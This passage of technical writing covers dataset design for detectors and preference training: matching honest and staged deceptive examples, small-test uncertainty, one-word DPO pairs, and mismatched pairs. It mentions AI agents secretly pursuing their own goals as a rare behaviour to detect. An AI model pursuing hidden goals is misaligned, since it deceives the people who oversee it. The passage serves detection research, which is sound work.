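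For rare behaviors, such as an AI agent secretly pursuing its own goal, there may be no natural positive examples to match. Builders can still give honest examples the same kinds of instruction, threat and conversation format as deceptive ones. The staging then no longer indicates which examples are deceptive, but this doesn't show that staged deception resembles the real thing. If a few natural cases turn up, they may be more useful for testing than for training, although a small test gives an imprecise estimate. For example, a detector that catches 16 of 20 cases could plausibly have a true catch rate between 58 and 92 percent.

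Matched examples can also be too similar to teach much. When the two answers in a preference pair differ by only one word, everything before that word cancels in the DPO loss. The pair gives precise information about the change but none about the rest of a good answer. Labeling mistakes are also more likely, because a judge has fewer differences to compare and a failed edit leaves two equally good answers with different labels. Near misses caused a related problem in Cai and colleagues' coding experiments.

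Pairs that differ too much are equally uninformative. Liu and colleagues discarded the mismatched comparisons that an ordinary reward model already predicted well, since most off-topic answers are easy to reject. But a detector trained only on closely matched prompts gets no training on the ordinary requests that make up most of its traffic. Builders can avoid both problems by adding matched pairs to a broader dataset in which each source still supplies both labels.
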